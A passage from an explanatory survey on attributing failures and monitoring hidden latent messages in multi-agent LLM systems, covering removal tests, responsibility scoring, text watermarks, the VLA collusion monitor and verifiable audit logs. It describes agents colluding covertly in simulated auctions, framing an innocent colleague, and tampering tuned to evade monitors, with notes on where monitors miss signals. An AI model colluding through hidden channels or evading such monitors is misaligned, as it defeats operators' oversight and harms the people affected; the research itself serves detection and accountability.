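In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) limited their teams to between four and six agents so that they could test every combination. With six agents, 100 tasks and three runs of each, testing every combination takes 18,900 runs, not counting the empty team. Removal scores require testing only the full team and six smaller teams, each missing one agent, which takes 2,100 runs. They found that removal scores identified the most important agents about as well as methods that needed more computation. This may not hold for teams whose members share most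 of their information, because the agents in the study had distinct roles, which probably limited duplication.

### What it means to remove an agent

An investigator can test what happens "without agent A" in several ways. Lu and colleagues compared deleting an agent with keeping its role and prompt but running it on a different model. One of their benchmarks was PlanCraft, which tests planning in the video game Minecraft. There, in teams with an orchestrator that assigns the work, deletion concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, particularly the orchestrator, while replacing the model spread the credit much more evenly. Investigators have to report which method they used, because deletion tests whether the system needs the role at all, and replacement tests whether it needs that particular model in the role.

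Asking a language model to predict the result of removing an agent takes less compute than rerunning the team without it. On PlanCraft, these predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. Stronger models weren't consistently more accurate. A model judging a latent system would have even less information, since it couldn't read what the missing agent had contributed.

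Latent chains add the problem of where to make the cut. In the earlier relay example, A's entry held 4, B's own input was 2, and the total at B's position was 5.5. An investigator could remove A in three ways:

- Delete A's entries just before C reads the cache. B's position still holds 5.5, so A seems to have contributed nothing to it.
- Set A's entry to zero and rerun B with the same attention weights. The total falls to 2.5, which puts A's contribution at 3.
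- Leave A out entirely and rerun B. All of B's attention now goes to its own input, so the total is $2 + 2 = 4$ and A's contribution is 1.5.

The last method comes closest to showing what would have happened without A. It requires recomputing everything after A, so the operator needs a working copy of the system as well as the stored cache.

An investigator who looks only at the agent that produced the answer can miss large contributions from other agents. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes agents that propose strategies, vote on each other's proposals and share a memory. The system seldom chose a model with 4 billion parameters to do the final work, but that model had a fairly high Shapley value on coding tasks because its votes and additions to the memory helped the other agents.

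A large removal effect doesn't prove that the system needed a second agent, because the receiver might have done equally well with a message it generated itself. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* therefore includes that comparison.

### A team with divided evidence

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) applied the removal test to a latent system in which the agents have different information. A planner reads the question and lists the evidence needed to answer it. Several specialists then work in parallel, each with its own share of the evidence. Each specialist writes a short statement, called a visible commitment, and passes its complete KV cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. The cache covers the specialist's prompt and five latent steps. In the text version, the coordinator gets only the commitments.

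The main test uses 65 problems from HiddenBench, a benchmark for group reasoning with scattered information. Each problem has about four specialists. They all get the shared facts, but each of the 253 hidden facts goes to exactly one specialist, and no specialist gets all the hidden facts.

Qwen3-4B matched the answer key exactly on 22 problems with caches (0.338) and 15 with text (0.231). The difference in proportions, 0.108, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.231. The cache version alone solved 12 problems and the text version alone solved five, a split that chance could easily produce (McNemar's test, p = 0.1435). The evidence is slightly stronger for F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. The scores were 0.486 with caches and 0.369 with text, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.233.

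Two replications make it more likely that caches have a real advantage over text. On the same 65 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 0.415 with caches and 0.262 with text (p = 0.0309). Brito and Baquero also split the evidence for 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents. Caches raised exact-match scores from 0.244 to 0.450 for the smaller model and from 0.378 to 0.528 for the larger one.

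However, the advantage may have little to do with latent reasoning. The cache includes the entries for each specialist's prompt, so the coordinator can attend to all the evidence, while the text version gives it only short summaries. A better comparison for HiddenBench is a single model that reads all the evidence as text. That model answered 18 of the 65 problems correctly and the cache version answered 22, which is weak evidence of a difference. The caches also took up about 279 megabytes per problem.

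#### Dropping a specialist

For the removal test, Brito and Baquero ran the system with every subset of specialists. They called a specialist essential if dropping it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In this separate run, the cache version got 21 answers right (an accuracy of 0.323) and the text version got 16 right (0.246). Ten of the 21 correct cache answers had at least one essential specialist, compared with seven of the 16 correct text answers.

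These proportions, 48 and 44 per cent, are almost the same. Brito and Baquero also report that removing the most important specialist lowered average accuracy more in the cache version, by 0.154 compared with 0.108. But those figures are ten and seven divided by 65, so the difference largely reflects that the cache version had more correct answers to lose. The test supports the claim that some cache answers depend on a particular specialist, but not that they depend on specialists more than text answers do.

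Some of the flips may also be accidental, since any change to a model's input can alter a borderline answer. Suppose removing an irrelevant specialist changes a correct answer 10 per cent of the time. With four such specialists, the chance that at least one removal changes the answer is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 per cent, if the removals act independently. A control that replaced each specialist's evidence with irrelevant text of the same length would show how often accidental flips happen.

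The other 11 correct answers stayed correct no matter which single specialist was removed. The remaining specialists may have had enough evidence between them, as in the example with two copies of the warning, or the coordinator may have guessed correctly. Removal scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Brito and Baquero rebuilt the input from each subset of specialists instead of deleting entries from a finished cache. This was the right choice for attribution, but dropping a specialist removes its evidence, prompt and latent steps together. An investigator could therefore conclude that an answer depended on a specialist's contribution, but not that it depended on anything the specialist worked out in its latent steps. Rerunning the specialist with its evidence intact but no latent steps would directly test whether those steps mattered.

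### Whether the rerun repeats the original

A removal test compares a changed run with the original, so any other difference between the two runs can look like an effect of the agent. For example, the system tested on HiddenBench always picks the most probable token, and two repeats of the main experiment reproduced its answers exactly. But the separate run for the removal test produced 21 correct cache answers instead of 22.

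Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured a related problem in a simulated working environment. They saved the environment at 24 points partway through a task, restored it and continued with a fixed set of actions. No language model was involved, but one tool failed at random. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state and started from the same random seed. Even so, they diverged from the original run at nine of the 24 points when the tool failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when it failed 20 per cent of the time.

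The saved state didn't include how far the original run was through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original. Before the repair, the restored copies had matched one another at all 24 points, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The final grades never differed either, so checking only outcomes would also have missed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such errors change what a language model does.

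They recommend replaying the unedited run first and reporting how often it matches the original. To replay a latent system, an operator would need to save the random state and the latent messages as well as the text inputs. If exact replay is impossible, as it may be with models hosted by another company, the investigator has to compare failure rates over many runs, as in an ablation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this approach to single steps. It generates a new version of a suspect step, continues the run from there and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. The evidence for its accuracy comes from artificial examples with known causes.

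Restarting a run partway through also leaves earlier damage in place. If an agent has already deleted a file, correcting the message it sent afterwards won't bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that measuring the full effect of such an error requires restarting from before it happened, or changing the environment as well as the message.

### From replay to a degree of responsibility

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine replay with a formal theory of causation. They designed their system for groups of robots and software agents under the command of language models. It works in five steps:

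1. The operator defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person.
2. The software collects every recorded message that could have led to the outcome. Each message has a signature and names the earlier messages it responds to.
3. It discards messages whose intended effects never happened, such as a dangerous command that another agent stopped in time.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome.
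5. It reruns the incident without each set, and reports the set as a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin fixed in advance.

Failing to act also counts as a possible cause if the agent should have intervened. For example, if a supervisor was required to order a halt and did not, the software tests what would have happened if the supervisor had ordered it.

An agent in a minimal set $X$ receives the responsibility degree

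$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $W$ is a set of other factors that the test holds at their actual values. If an agent belongs to several such sets, it gets the highest degree among them. In all of Du and Chen's incident types, $W$ can be empty, so the degree is one divided by the size of the set. When A and B have the same warning, preventing the success requires removing both, so each gets 1/2. When they have complementary facts, removing either one is enough, so each gets 1.

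| What A and B know | Removal scores (A, B, C) | Shapley values | Responsibility degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same decisive fact | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Complementary facts | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

In this example, only the responsibility degrees identify both contributors in each case and distinguish the two cases. They need not add up to one, so they are not shares of the blame.

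#### How well it works

Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model teams solving school arithmetic problems with deliberately inserted faults. Each team has a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines their answers and a verifier. The error score measures the distance between the reported responsibilities and the true ones. A language model that read the log scored 0.589, Shapley values scored 0.223, and the version of Audita that could run without an answer key scored 0.159. But Du and Chen define the true responsibilities using the same theory as Audita, while Shapley values measure something else, so part of Audita's advantage comes from how the test defines the truth. On the smallest of the three models tested, Shapley values did better than Audita.

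In a simulated factory, Audita recovered the planted responsibilities exactly. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents that no agent had caused, whereas the language-model judges always blamed an agent, even though they were allowed to answer "none". These results show that the method handles the structures it was built for, but they don't establish that it works on physical robots or commercial systems.

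Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the incident. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time and the right step 32.1 per cent. Ordinary judges using the same model scored 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for the agent and 25.5 to 33.7 per cent for the step.

Computing time also limits the test, because the search takes roughly twice as long with each additional candidate. Eight candidates took 0.92 seconds, 12 took 15 seconds and 14 took 62 seconds. Du and Chen put the practical limit near eight if the search must finish within one second. An investigator working after an accident can wait longer. At the same rate, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days, so investigators of an incident with hundreds of agents would first need another way to narrow the list. Replaying language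 models would also take longer than replaying a simple simulation.

Audita also assumes that all coordination passes through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31 per cent of it elsewhere, the audit missed 0.157 of responsibility. The software never assigned too much responsibility to anyone in 1,200 simulated incidents, so the missing records led to missed causes rather than false ones. A latent message that nobody stores is also missing from the record. In a LatentMAS chain that discards its caches, every message between agents would be missing, although an exact copy of the system could regenerate them. The 0.157 figure comes from one simulation and can't be used to estimate the loss in such a chain.

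### Contribution and fault

An agent can cause a harmful outcome without doing anything wrong. Suppose an agent's job is to copy a supplier's bank details from a company database, and someone has put false details there. The agent copies them correctly, which leads to a fraudulent payment. Removing the agent would have prevented the payment, so it gets a high removal score. But correcting the agent would be pointless, because the fault lies in the database.

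Du and Chen separate these questions by borrowing four elements from the law of negligence:

- **Duty:** what the agent was supposed to do.
- **Breach:** whether it failed to do it.
- **Causation:** whether the failure made a difference.
- **Harm:** what the outcome cost.

Removal scores, Shapley values and responsibility degrees measure only causation. Audita finds an agent culpable only if it both breached a duty and contributed to the outcome. An agent that skipped a required check is therefore in breach but not culpable if its command never took effect.

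The distinction between causing harm and being culpable for it matters most when an agent tries to shift the blame. In one of Du and Chen's attacks, an agent issues a harmful command only if it has received a message from a particular colleague. Removing that harmless message would prevent the harm, so a removal test implicates the innocent colleague. Across 600 simulated incidents of this attack and a similar one, the innocent agent always received the maximum responsibility degree, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had met its duties.

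The finding also depends on which duties the operator registers. Applying a different standard to the same causal facts reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8 per cent of cases. In the arithmetic teams, 138 of 145 failures involved both a solver and the aggregator, largely because the aggregator had a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the failure. The same disagreement arose over verifiers in text logs. Du and Chen intend their results as evidence for people and courts to consider, not as a division of legal liability.

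A solver may follow every instruction, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can clear every honest mistake of this kind and also catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

When agents exchange latent messages, fault is harder to establish than causation. An investigator can test causation by removing or replaying a message without understanding it. Fault depends on whether an agent breached a duty, and one of Audita's duties requires a solver's reported answer to match its own working. If that working consists of latent steps, nobody can check the match without a decoder that reads them reliably. An operator of such agents would probably have to define duties in terms of records that remain readable, such as tool calls and final outputs.

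### Marks in the final text

Every method so far needs a system that someone can rerun, or at least a log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers what an investigator can do with neither, for example after someone has pasted the agents' report into an email. In its method, implicit execution tracing, each agent leaves a statistical mark in the words it generates.

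Each agent has its own secret key. Before the agent picks a token, the software slightly raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. A reader won't notice the difference, but over many tokens, the agent picks the favoured ones more often than chance would predict. An auditor with all the keys computes how well each token $y_j$ fits each agent $a$, written $x_j(a)$, and averages this over a window of $w$ tokens:

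$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average score over a stretch of text probably wrote it. A lasting change in the scores indicates where one agent stopped writing and another began.

With four to six agents, the marking method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right author. Language models given only the unmarked text got less than 33 per cent right. Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs. The best of three analysis methods then identified the agent at fault only 4.2 per cent of the time. With authorship recovered from the marks, the best score was 24.5 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the intact logs. The agents must add the marks themselves, and heavy rewriting gradually erases them. Nian and colleagues did not test the method against agents that try to remove or forge marks.

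The marks identify which agent generated the words, but not which agents influenced them. In the latent version of the bee problem, only the solver picks tokens, so the software has nowhere to put the other agents' marks. A perfect trace would assign every word of the answer to the solver, even if the solution came entirely from the planner's cache. The trace would be correct about authorship, but it would give the investigator no reason to examine the other three agents.

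Text-based teams have a milder form of this problem, because one agent can restate another's idea in its own words. Nian and colleagues say that their method recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. In a team like Brito and Baquero's, marks could authenticate the specialists' written commitments if the final report quoted them, but the caches would still influence the coordinator without leaving a mark of their own.

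## Statistical monitoring of hidden messages

Removal tests and decoders are mostly useful after something has gone wrong. A statistical monitor can warn an operator while the system is running, without decoding the messages. It learns the numerical patterns of ordinary messages and raises an alert when a new message, or the action that follows it, is too different.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (August 2026) describe a monitor of this kind called Verifiable Latent Alignments (VLA). They assume that a platform hosts the agents and can therefore copy their latent messages and observe their public actions, but has no examples of future attacks. VLA therefore learns only from ordinary messages, and the researchers use labelled attacks only to evaluate it.

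### Linking each message to an action

For each interaction it monitors, VLA records the message, whether it was delivered, the hidden states of the sender and receiver, and the receiver's score for each action it could take. A shared identifier links this private record to the public action that followed. Matching records to actions by time would be less reliable because several messages might arrive just before one action.

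The identifier shows which message preceded which action, but not whether the message caused the action. VLA calculates separate scores for how unusual the message is and how much it changed the action.

### How unusual the message is

VLA treats the message and a readout of the receiver's state as one list of $m$ numbers, $x_1$ to $x_m$. From ordinary messages in the same context, meaning the same prompt, agent's objective and version of the task, the software calculates each number's average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. It then scores the new message in two steps:

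$$z_j = \frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad S_1 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_m^2}{m}$$

The anomaly score $S_1$ is calculated by measuring how many standard deviations each number in a message is from its average, squaring the results and averaging them. An ordinary message scores about 1. If every number were three standard deviations from its average, the score would be 9.

Averaging can hide a change that affects only a few numbers. With Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, the list would have 2,048 numbers. If ten of them were five standard deviations from their averages, the score would rise by only about 0.12. The formula also treats each number separately, so it can miss an unusual combination of values that are each normal. As with a decoder, an operator would have to refit the monitor after modifying the weights.

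The score measures how unusual a message is, not whether it is harmful. A message about a rare but legitimate request may score high, and a harmful message may score low.

### Whether the message changed the action

Hidden communication may affect what agents do even when the signal itself looks normal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that this could make it detectable through the agents' actions. VLA's influence score relies on the same idea. It compares $p$, the probabilities of the receiver's possible actions with the message, with $q$, their probabilities in a matched control. When lower values of the action $a$ are the harmful ones, as with bids that a cartel wants to keep down, the score is

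$$S_2 = \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term measures how far the message lowers the average action. The second measures any change in the probabilities, including changes that leave the average the same.

Suppose a bidder in the control offers 100 credits with probability 0.2 and 110 with probability 0.8, so its average offer is 108. With the message, the probabilities swap and the average falls to 102. The first term is 6 and the second is about 4.2 (with natural logarithms), so the score is about 10.2. If the message had instead raised the average from 102 to 108, the first term would be 0, but the second would still be about 4.2. A helpful message can therefore also have a high influence score. In Cheng and colleagues' code-word task, an honest message nearly always gave the receiver an answer it could otherwise only guess,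 so such a message would probably score highly.

VLA's preferred control is a run in which the receiver has the same objective but the software blocks the message. If there isn't one, it uses a run with an ordinary message, and failing that, one in which the agents act independently. Blocking the message leaves the harmful objective in place, so it can separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the agent's instructions. However, the swap tests on LatentMAS showed that receiving any message can have a large effect, so it would help operators to run both a blocked-message control and an ordinary-message control.

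The influence score also requires a list of possible actions and a decision about which of them are harmful. Both are easy to produce for an agent that places bids but much harder for one that writes a report.

### Combining the scores

VLA's third score comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each message as a short list of active features, here at most 16. The score rises if the network reconstructs the message badly or if the message activates features that are rare or absent in ordinary messages. Investigators can start from the active features, but someone still has to work out what they represent. Kaur and colleagues treat this score as an aid for interpreting alerts, not as a standalone detector.

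The threshold for each score is its 95th percentile among ordinary messages, so about 5 per cent of ordinary messages should exceed it. In the main version of the monitor, a message must exceed the anomaly threshold before its influence counts, and the influence threshold before its features count. An alternative version drops these conditions and adds the logarithms of the three scores, after adjusting each for its threshold.

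### The auction test

Kaur and colleagues tested VLA in a simulated auction where some bidders belonged to a cartel trying to keep prices down. They used four models with 0.6 to about 7 billion parameters. In some tests the sender and receiver came from the same model family, and in others they came from different families and were connected by an adapter fitted on ordinary messages.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

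| Monitor | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score alone | 0.758 | 0.628 |
| Influence score alone | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Sparse features alone | 0.781 | 0.629 |
| All three, with gates | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| All three, added together | 0.824 | 0.643 |

The gates probably help because they prevent a very unusual message that changes nothing from getting a high combined score. When the scores are simply added, a large anomaly can make up for a lack of influence.

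These figures don't measure how well VLA detects hidden messages specifically, because the harmful cases include some in which the cartel communicated in public text while the latent channel stayed neutral. If the two kinds of case were equally common, an AUROC of 0.75 could mean perfect detection of one kind and guessing on the other.

A second test, using Qwen3-0.6B in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, counted only latent collusion as harmful. The influence score ranked every case correctly in all eight settings, while the anomaly score ranged from 0.500 to 0.667. The gated monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000, and did worse than influence alone in three settings. This is partly because VLA stores a message even when the software blocks it, so the anomaly score gives little basis for distinguishing blocked messages from delivered ones.

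The perfect influence scores are less impressive than they look because each setting had only two to 12 groups of test cases, with one harmful case and three harmless ones in each. VLA also had a matched control for each case it scored, because the experimenters had already run every condition. A deployed monitor would have to run the receiver again without the message, ideally before allowing the action. Under the published matching rule, a blocked case could apparently serve as its own control. Its influence would then automatically be zero, so part of the separation would result from the matching rule itself.

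The attack was also simple. The experimenters supplied one fixed hidden signal and told the receiver to expect private information, so the test can't show whether VLA would detect a signal that agents developed themselves. Results from agents that talk in text give some reason for doubt. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on agents instructed to collude, then tested the probes on agents that approved each other's work without any such instruction. Three of their five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.728. VLA doesn't learn from examples of collusion, so it may generalise better, but nobody has tested this.

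Kaur and colleagues also report that, with 100 bidders, VLA inspected at most 20 messages, equal to 0.202 per cent of the number of possible sender–receiver pairs. These were the scheduled messages between cartel members, so an operator who didn't know which bidders belonged to the cartel would have to monitor many more.

A good detection score doesn't show how much harm the messages did, either. The hidden signal reduced auction revenue by 11 to 12 credits for three of the models but by only 0.62 credits for Vicuna-7B, even though VLA's AUROC for that model was 0.994.

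Once VLA raises an alert, the platform can intervene. In the test, the most thorough intervention reran the selected senders under neutral instructions and gave the selected receivers ordinary messages in place of the suspect ones. It reduced the share of very low bids from the cartel by 47.3 percentage points and fully restored normal bidding, a result that was guaranteed because the replacements came from the same neutral runs that defined normal bidding. Instructing only the selected agents to act independently reduced low bids by 2 points.

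### Why most alerts may be false

Harmful messages are presumably rare in a working system, and AUROC does not account for this. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, and a single alarm has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It will flag about 500 of the 9,990 harmless messages. If it also flags nine of the 10 harmful ones, the operator has about 509 alerts to check, and fewer than 2 per cent of them are correct.

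The share of alerts that are correct is called precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of messages are harmful, and the alarm goes off for a fraction $T$ of harmful messages and $F$ of harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

The same problem affects detectors that read ordinary logs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's tool calls. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2 per cent of sessions, its precision was only 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. In the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets, so precision measured there would be much higher than in practice. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and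 Attribution* (2026) had a precision of 0.97 or more in tests where 87 per cent of runs had failed. With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the expected precision would be 0.25 if 5 per cent of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1 per cent did.

#### Requiring a second test

An operator can reduce false alerts by flagging a message only if it fails two tests, such as the anomaly and influence tests. Suppose the second test, like the first, has a 5 per cent false-positive rate and catches nine in ten harmful messages. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 5 per cent of the 500 false alerts remain, or about 25. Together, the tests catch about eight of the 10 harmful messages instead of nine. That leaves about 33 alerts, few enough for someone to investigate, and about a quarter of them are correct.

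Independence here means that a harmless message that sets off the first alarm is no more likely than any other harmless message to set off the second. If this isn't true, the improvement can be much smaller:

| Share of the first test's false alerts that the second repeats | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 24% |
| 20% | 100 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 250 | 3.1% |

VLA's tests probably aren't independent. A message about an unusual but legitimate request may look unlike other messages and also affect the receiver's action more. The anomaly and feature scores are even more closely related, because they use the same stored numbers. In the larger auctions, the two scores had identical AUROCs in all eight settings, so requiring both might remove few false alerts.

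An operator can measure the overlap by running both tests on messages known to be harmless, but this takes many messages. If the tests are independent, both tests flag only one harmless message in 400, so 4,000 messages would produce only about ten examples.

#### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor can also wait for several suspicious messages before raising an alert, because alerting at the first high score often causes false alerts in long runs. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate and independent errors, a run of 20 harmless messages has a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one false alert.

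Rose and colleagues describe a method that controls the error rate for the whole run. The monitor converts each new score into a factor $E_t$ and multiplies it by the running total:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}E_t, \qquad W_0 = 1$$

The monitor raises an alert when $W_t$, the product of the factors so far, reaches $1/\alpha$. The chance that this ever happens in a harmless run is at most $\alpha$, provided that each factor averages no more than 1 for harmless messages, whatever came before. To keep the chance of a false alert to at most 1 per cent, the threshold is set at 100. One message with a factor of 3 would not reach it, but five in a row would, since $3^5 = 243$.

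This method doesn't require the messages to be independent, but it needs an accurate model of harmless behaviour. It also delays the alert, so it can't stop a single message that causes harm immediately. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale testing to future work.

### Thresholds that stop working

A false-positive rate measured on one set of messages may not hold on another. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) applied a probe to the hidden states of groups of agents that discuss a decision in text and then vote. They set the probe's threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms. The actual rate was 2.5 per cent when they moved the probe from committee decisions to code reviews, and 4 per cent in the other direction.

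The failure was worse with agents fine-tuned to pursue the collusive goal without any instruction in the prompt. The probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. But at the original threshold it also flagged 21 per cent of runs with agents fine-tuned on honest behaviour and 28 per cent of runs with the unmodified model. An operator can often fix this by resetting the threshold using harmless messages from the new setting, which doesn't require examples of collusion. VLA's thresholds would presumably also need resetting whenever the tasks, prompts or models changed.

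Mohsin and Rahman also show that an alert may reflect an instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. They included agents that were told to collude and refused. A probe trained by the published method couldn't tell these agents from the ones that colluded (AUROC 0.46), so it was mostly detecting the instruction. VLA's blocked control helps guard against this error because the agent has the same objective with and without the message. An alert based only on unusual hidden states lacks that control, so it would be weak evidence that an agent agreed to do anything wrong.

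Deliberate tampering is harder to deal with than a change of task. Brito and Baquero tested shared caches and found that neither screening by magnitude nor a learned filter worked reliably against tampering adapted to evade them. VLA's anomaly score could have the same weakness, because it also flags messages outside the normal range. Its influence score may be harder to evade, because a message must change the receiver's behaviour to do harm through the receiver. But the score helps only if the operator has a trustworthy control and monitors the affected actions.

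## Records that can be verified and replayed

Monitors, decoders and swap tests all need the original latent message or a faithful copy. Software normally discards these messages when a run ends, which leaves later investigators with nothing to test. Operators therefore have to decide in advance what to keep and how to show that nobody has altered it.

### What a record needs to contain

Replay requires the most detailed record. To run a receiver again on a stored message, an operator needs the message's numbers (the payload), the layers and positions they came from, the receiver's own prompt and the exact version of the model. Many models encode word order in the keys, so if the software reloads a cache at the wrong positions, the receiver will attend to it differently even though every number is correct. Liu lists such mismatches among the recurring failures in latent systems.

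| Item | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The payload | Replaying the receiver, swapping messages, decoding |
| A digest of the payload | Detecting later changes, but not replay |
| Sender, receiver, session and time | Tracing the message to an agent and a point in the run |
| Exact version of each model and adapter | Replay, and choosing a decoder that fits |
| Layers, positions, shape and precision | Loading the payload back correctly |
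| Prompts, tool results and number of latent steps | Rebuilding a message that nobody stored |
| State of the random number generator | Repeating the same sampled output |
| The action that followed | Connecting the message to its consequences |

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte digest, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest. An auditor who has the digest can confirm that a cache is the one the receiver used, but nobody can reconstruct the cache from the digest. A log that contains only digests can therefore reveal alterations but can't support replay.

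Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose a format that covers many of these items. They designed it for ordinary agents that work in text. The harness writes a record whenever information moves, for example when an agent reads a web page, shortens its history or hands a task to another agent. Each record contains the time, the step, the responsible agent or person, and digests of what went in and what came out. It also includes the digest of the record before it:

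$$d_i = \text{SHA-256}(r_i \,\|\, d_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the content of record $i$, and $\|$ joins the two parts. If an intruder deletes record 40, record 41 no longer matches the record before it. An operator who controls the whole store could still recalculate every digest from record 40 onwards. Shah and Kathrotia leave that case out of scope. Regularly depositing the latest digest with an outside body would make such rewriting detectable.

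The records are small and quick to write. They average 524 bytes each, and the median write time ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of event.

Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study that shows why the text of a request may be an incomplete record even for a single agent. Sometimes an agent tries one approach, abandons it and returns to an earlier point. The harness deletes the abandoned text from the request, but the model server may still hold the cache for it. In 25 of the 63 cases audited, this leftover cache changed a protected decision. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. An investigator who reran the logged request with a fresh cache in those cases would therefore have got a different decision, with nothing to explain the original one. To prevent this, the record has to identify the cache that was in use. Companies that rent a model through a commercial interface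 often can't see the cache, so the proposed format includes a way to mark its state as unknown.

To test the format, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 simulated tasks and planted faults in half of them. With the full records, their software detected 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs, raised no false alarms, and traced 98.3 per cent of the faults to the right step. Records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software, were enough to detect only 23.3 per cent of the faulty runs. The near-perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers planted exactly the kinds of fault that the format's fields cover. A more useful result is that, without the links between inputs and outputs, the software found the right step only 48.3 per cent of the time. A latent system would need the same links to show which earlier messages went into each cache.

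### What full storage costs

For each position, a model stores one key and one value in every layer, for every key-value head. (Heads are attention calculations that run side by side. In Qwen3-4B, 32 of them share eight sets of keys and values to save memory.) The storage per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

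Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, which gives

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

A message of 1,000 positions therefore takes up about 147 megabytes. Brito and Baquero report an average of 279.03 megabytes per problem, or about 1,890 positions. With roughly four specialists per problem, each accounts for a little under 490 positions, a plausible length for a prompt that includes a list of facts. The average for Qwen3-8B, the larger model, was exactly the same because it has the same number of layers and key-value heads.

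Only five of each specialist's positions are latent steps. They make up about 1 per cent of the cache, and the rest comes from prompts that already exist as text. An operator could therefore store just the prompts and latent vectors and rebuild the cache from them. Each vector has 2,560 numbers, so the vectors for a whole problem take up about 100 kilobytes.

The table applies these figures to an imaginary service that handles a million such problems a day and keeps its records for six months. The last row assumes four 524-byte records per problem.

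| What the operator keeps | Per problem | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Complete caches | 279 MB | 51 petabytes |
| Prompts and latent vectors | About 0.11 MB | 20 terabytes |
| Digests and identifying details only | About 0.002 MB | 0.4 terabytes |

Each LatentMAS message includes the earlier agents' entries, so storing every message in full would also duplicate data. If each agent adds the same number of positions, the three messages in a four-agent chain contain six blocks of entries, but only three different ones. An operator can store each block once and log which blocks each receiver got.

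#### Keeping a sample

Keeping complete caches for one run in 100 would cut the imaginary service's storage from 279 terabytes a day to 2.8. A random sample is good for checking a monitor's false-alarm rate or training a decoder. It is unreliable for investigating a single incident, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the caches from that run were not kept.

The software should sample whole runs. If it selected each message independently with a probability of 1 per cent, it would keep all three messages from a four-agent chain only once in a million runs.

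An operator could also keep everything for a day, then delete all but the random sample and any runs that a monitor flagged. This would preserve the evidence of failures that someone notices quickly. If a fraud came to light a month later, the evidence would probably be gone unless a monitor had flagged the run.

#### Compressing the messages

Storing each number in eight bits instead of 16 halves the size of a cache, and four bits quarters it. In a test on GSM8K, *KVMARK* found that 8-bit conversion did not reduce accuracy, which was 92.4 per cent before and 93.0 per cent after. But individual answers may change even when average accuracy does not fall, and an investigator may be interested in only one answer. Liu recommends judging compression by how well the receiver performs per byte sent, because a numerically accurate copy may preserve the wrong details.

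If the software compresses the cache before the receiver reads it, the stored copy is exactly what the receiver used. If it compresses only the archived copy, a replay is approximate and the archived copy no longer matches the digest of the original.

#### Rebuilding a message

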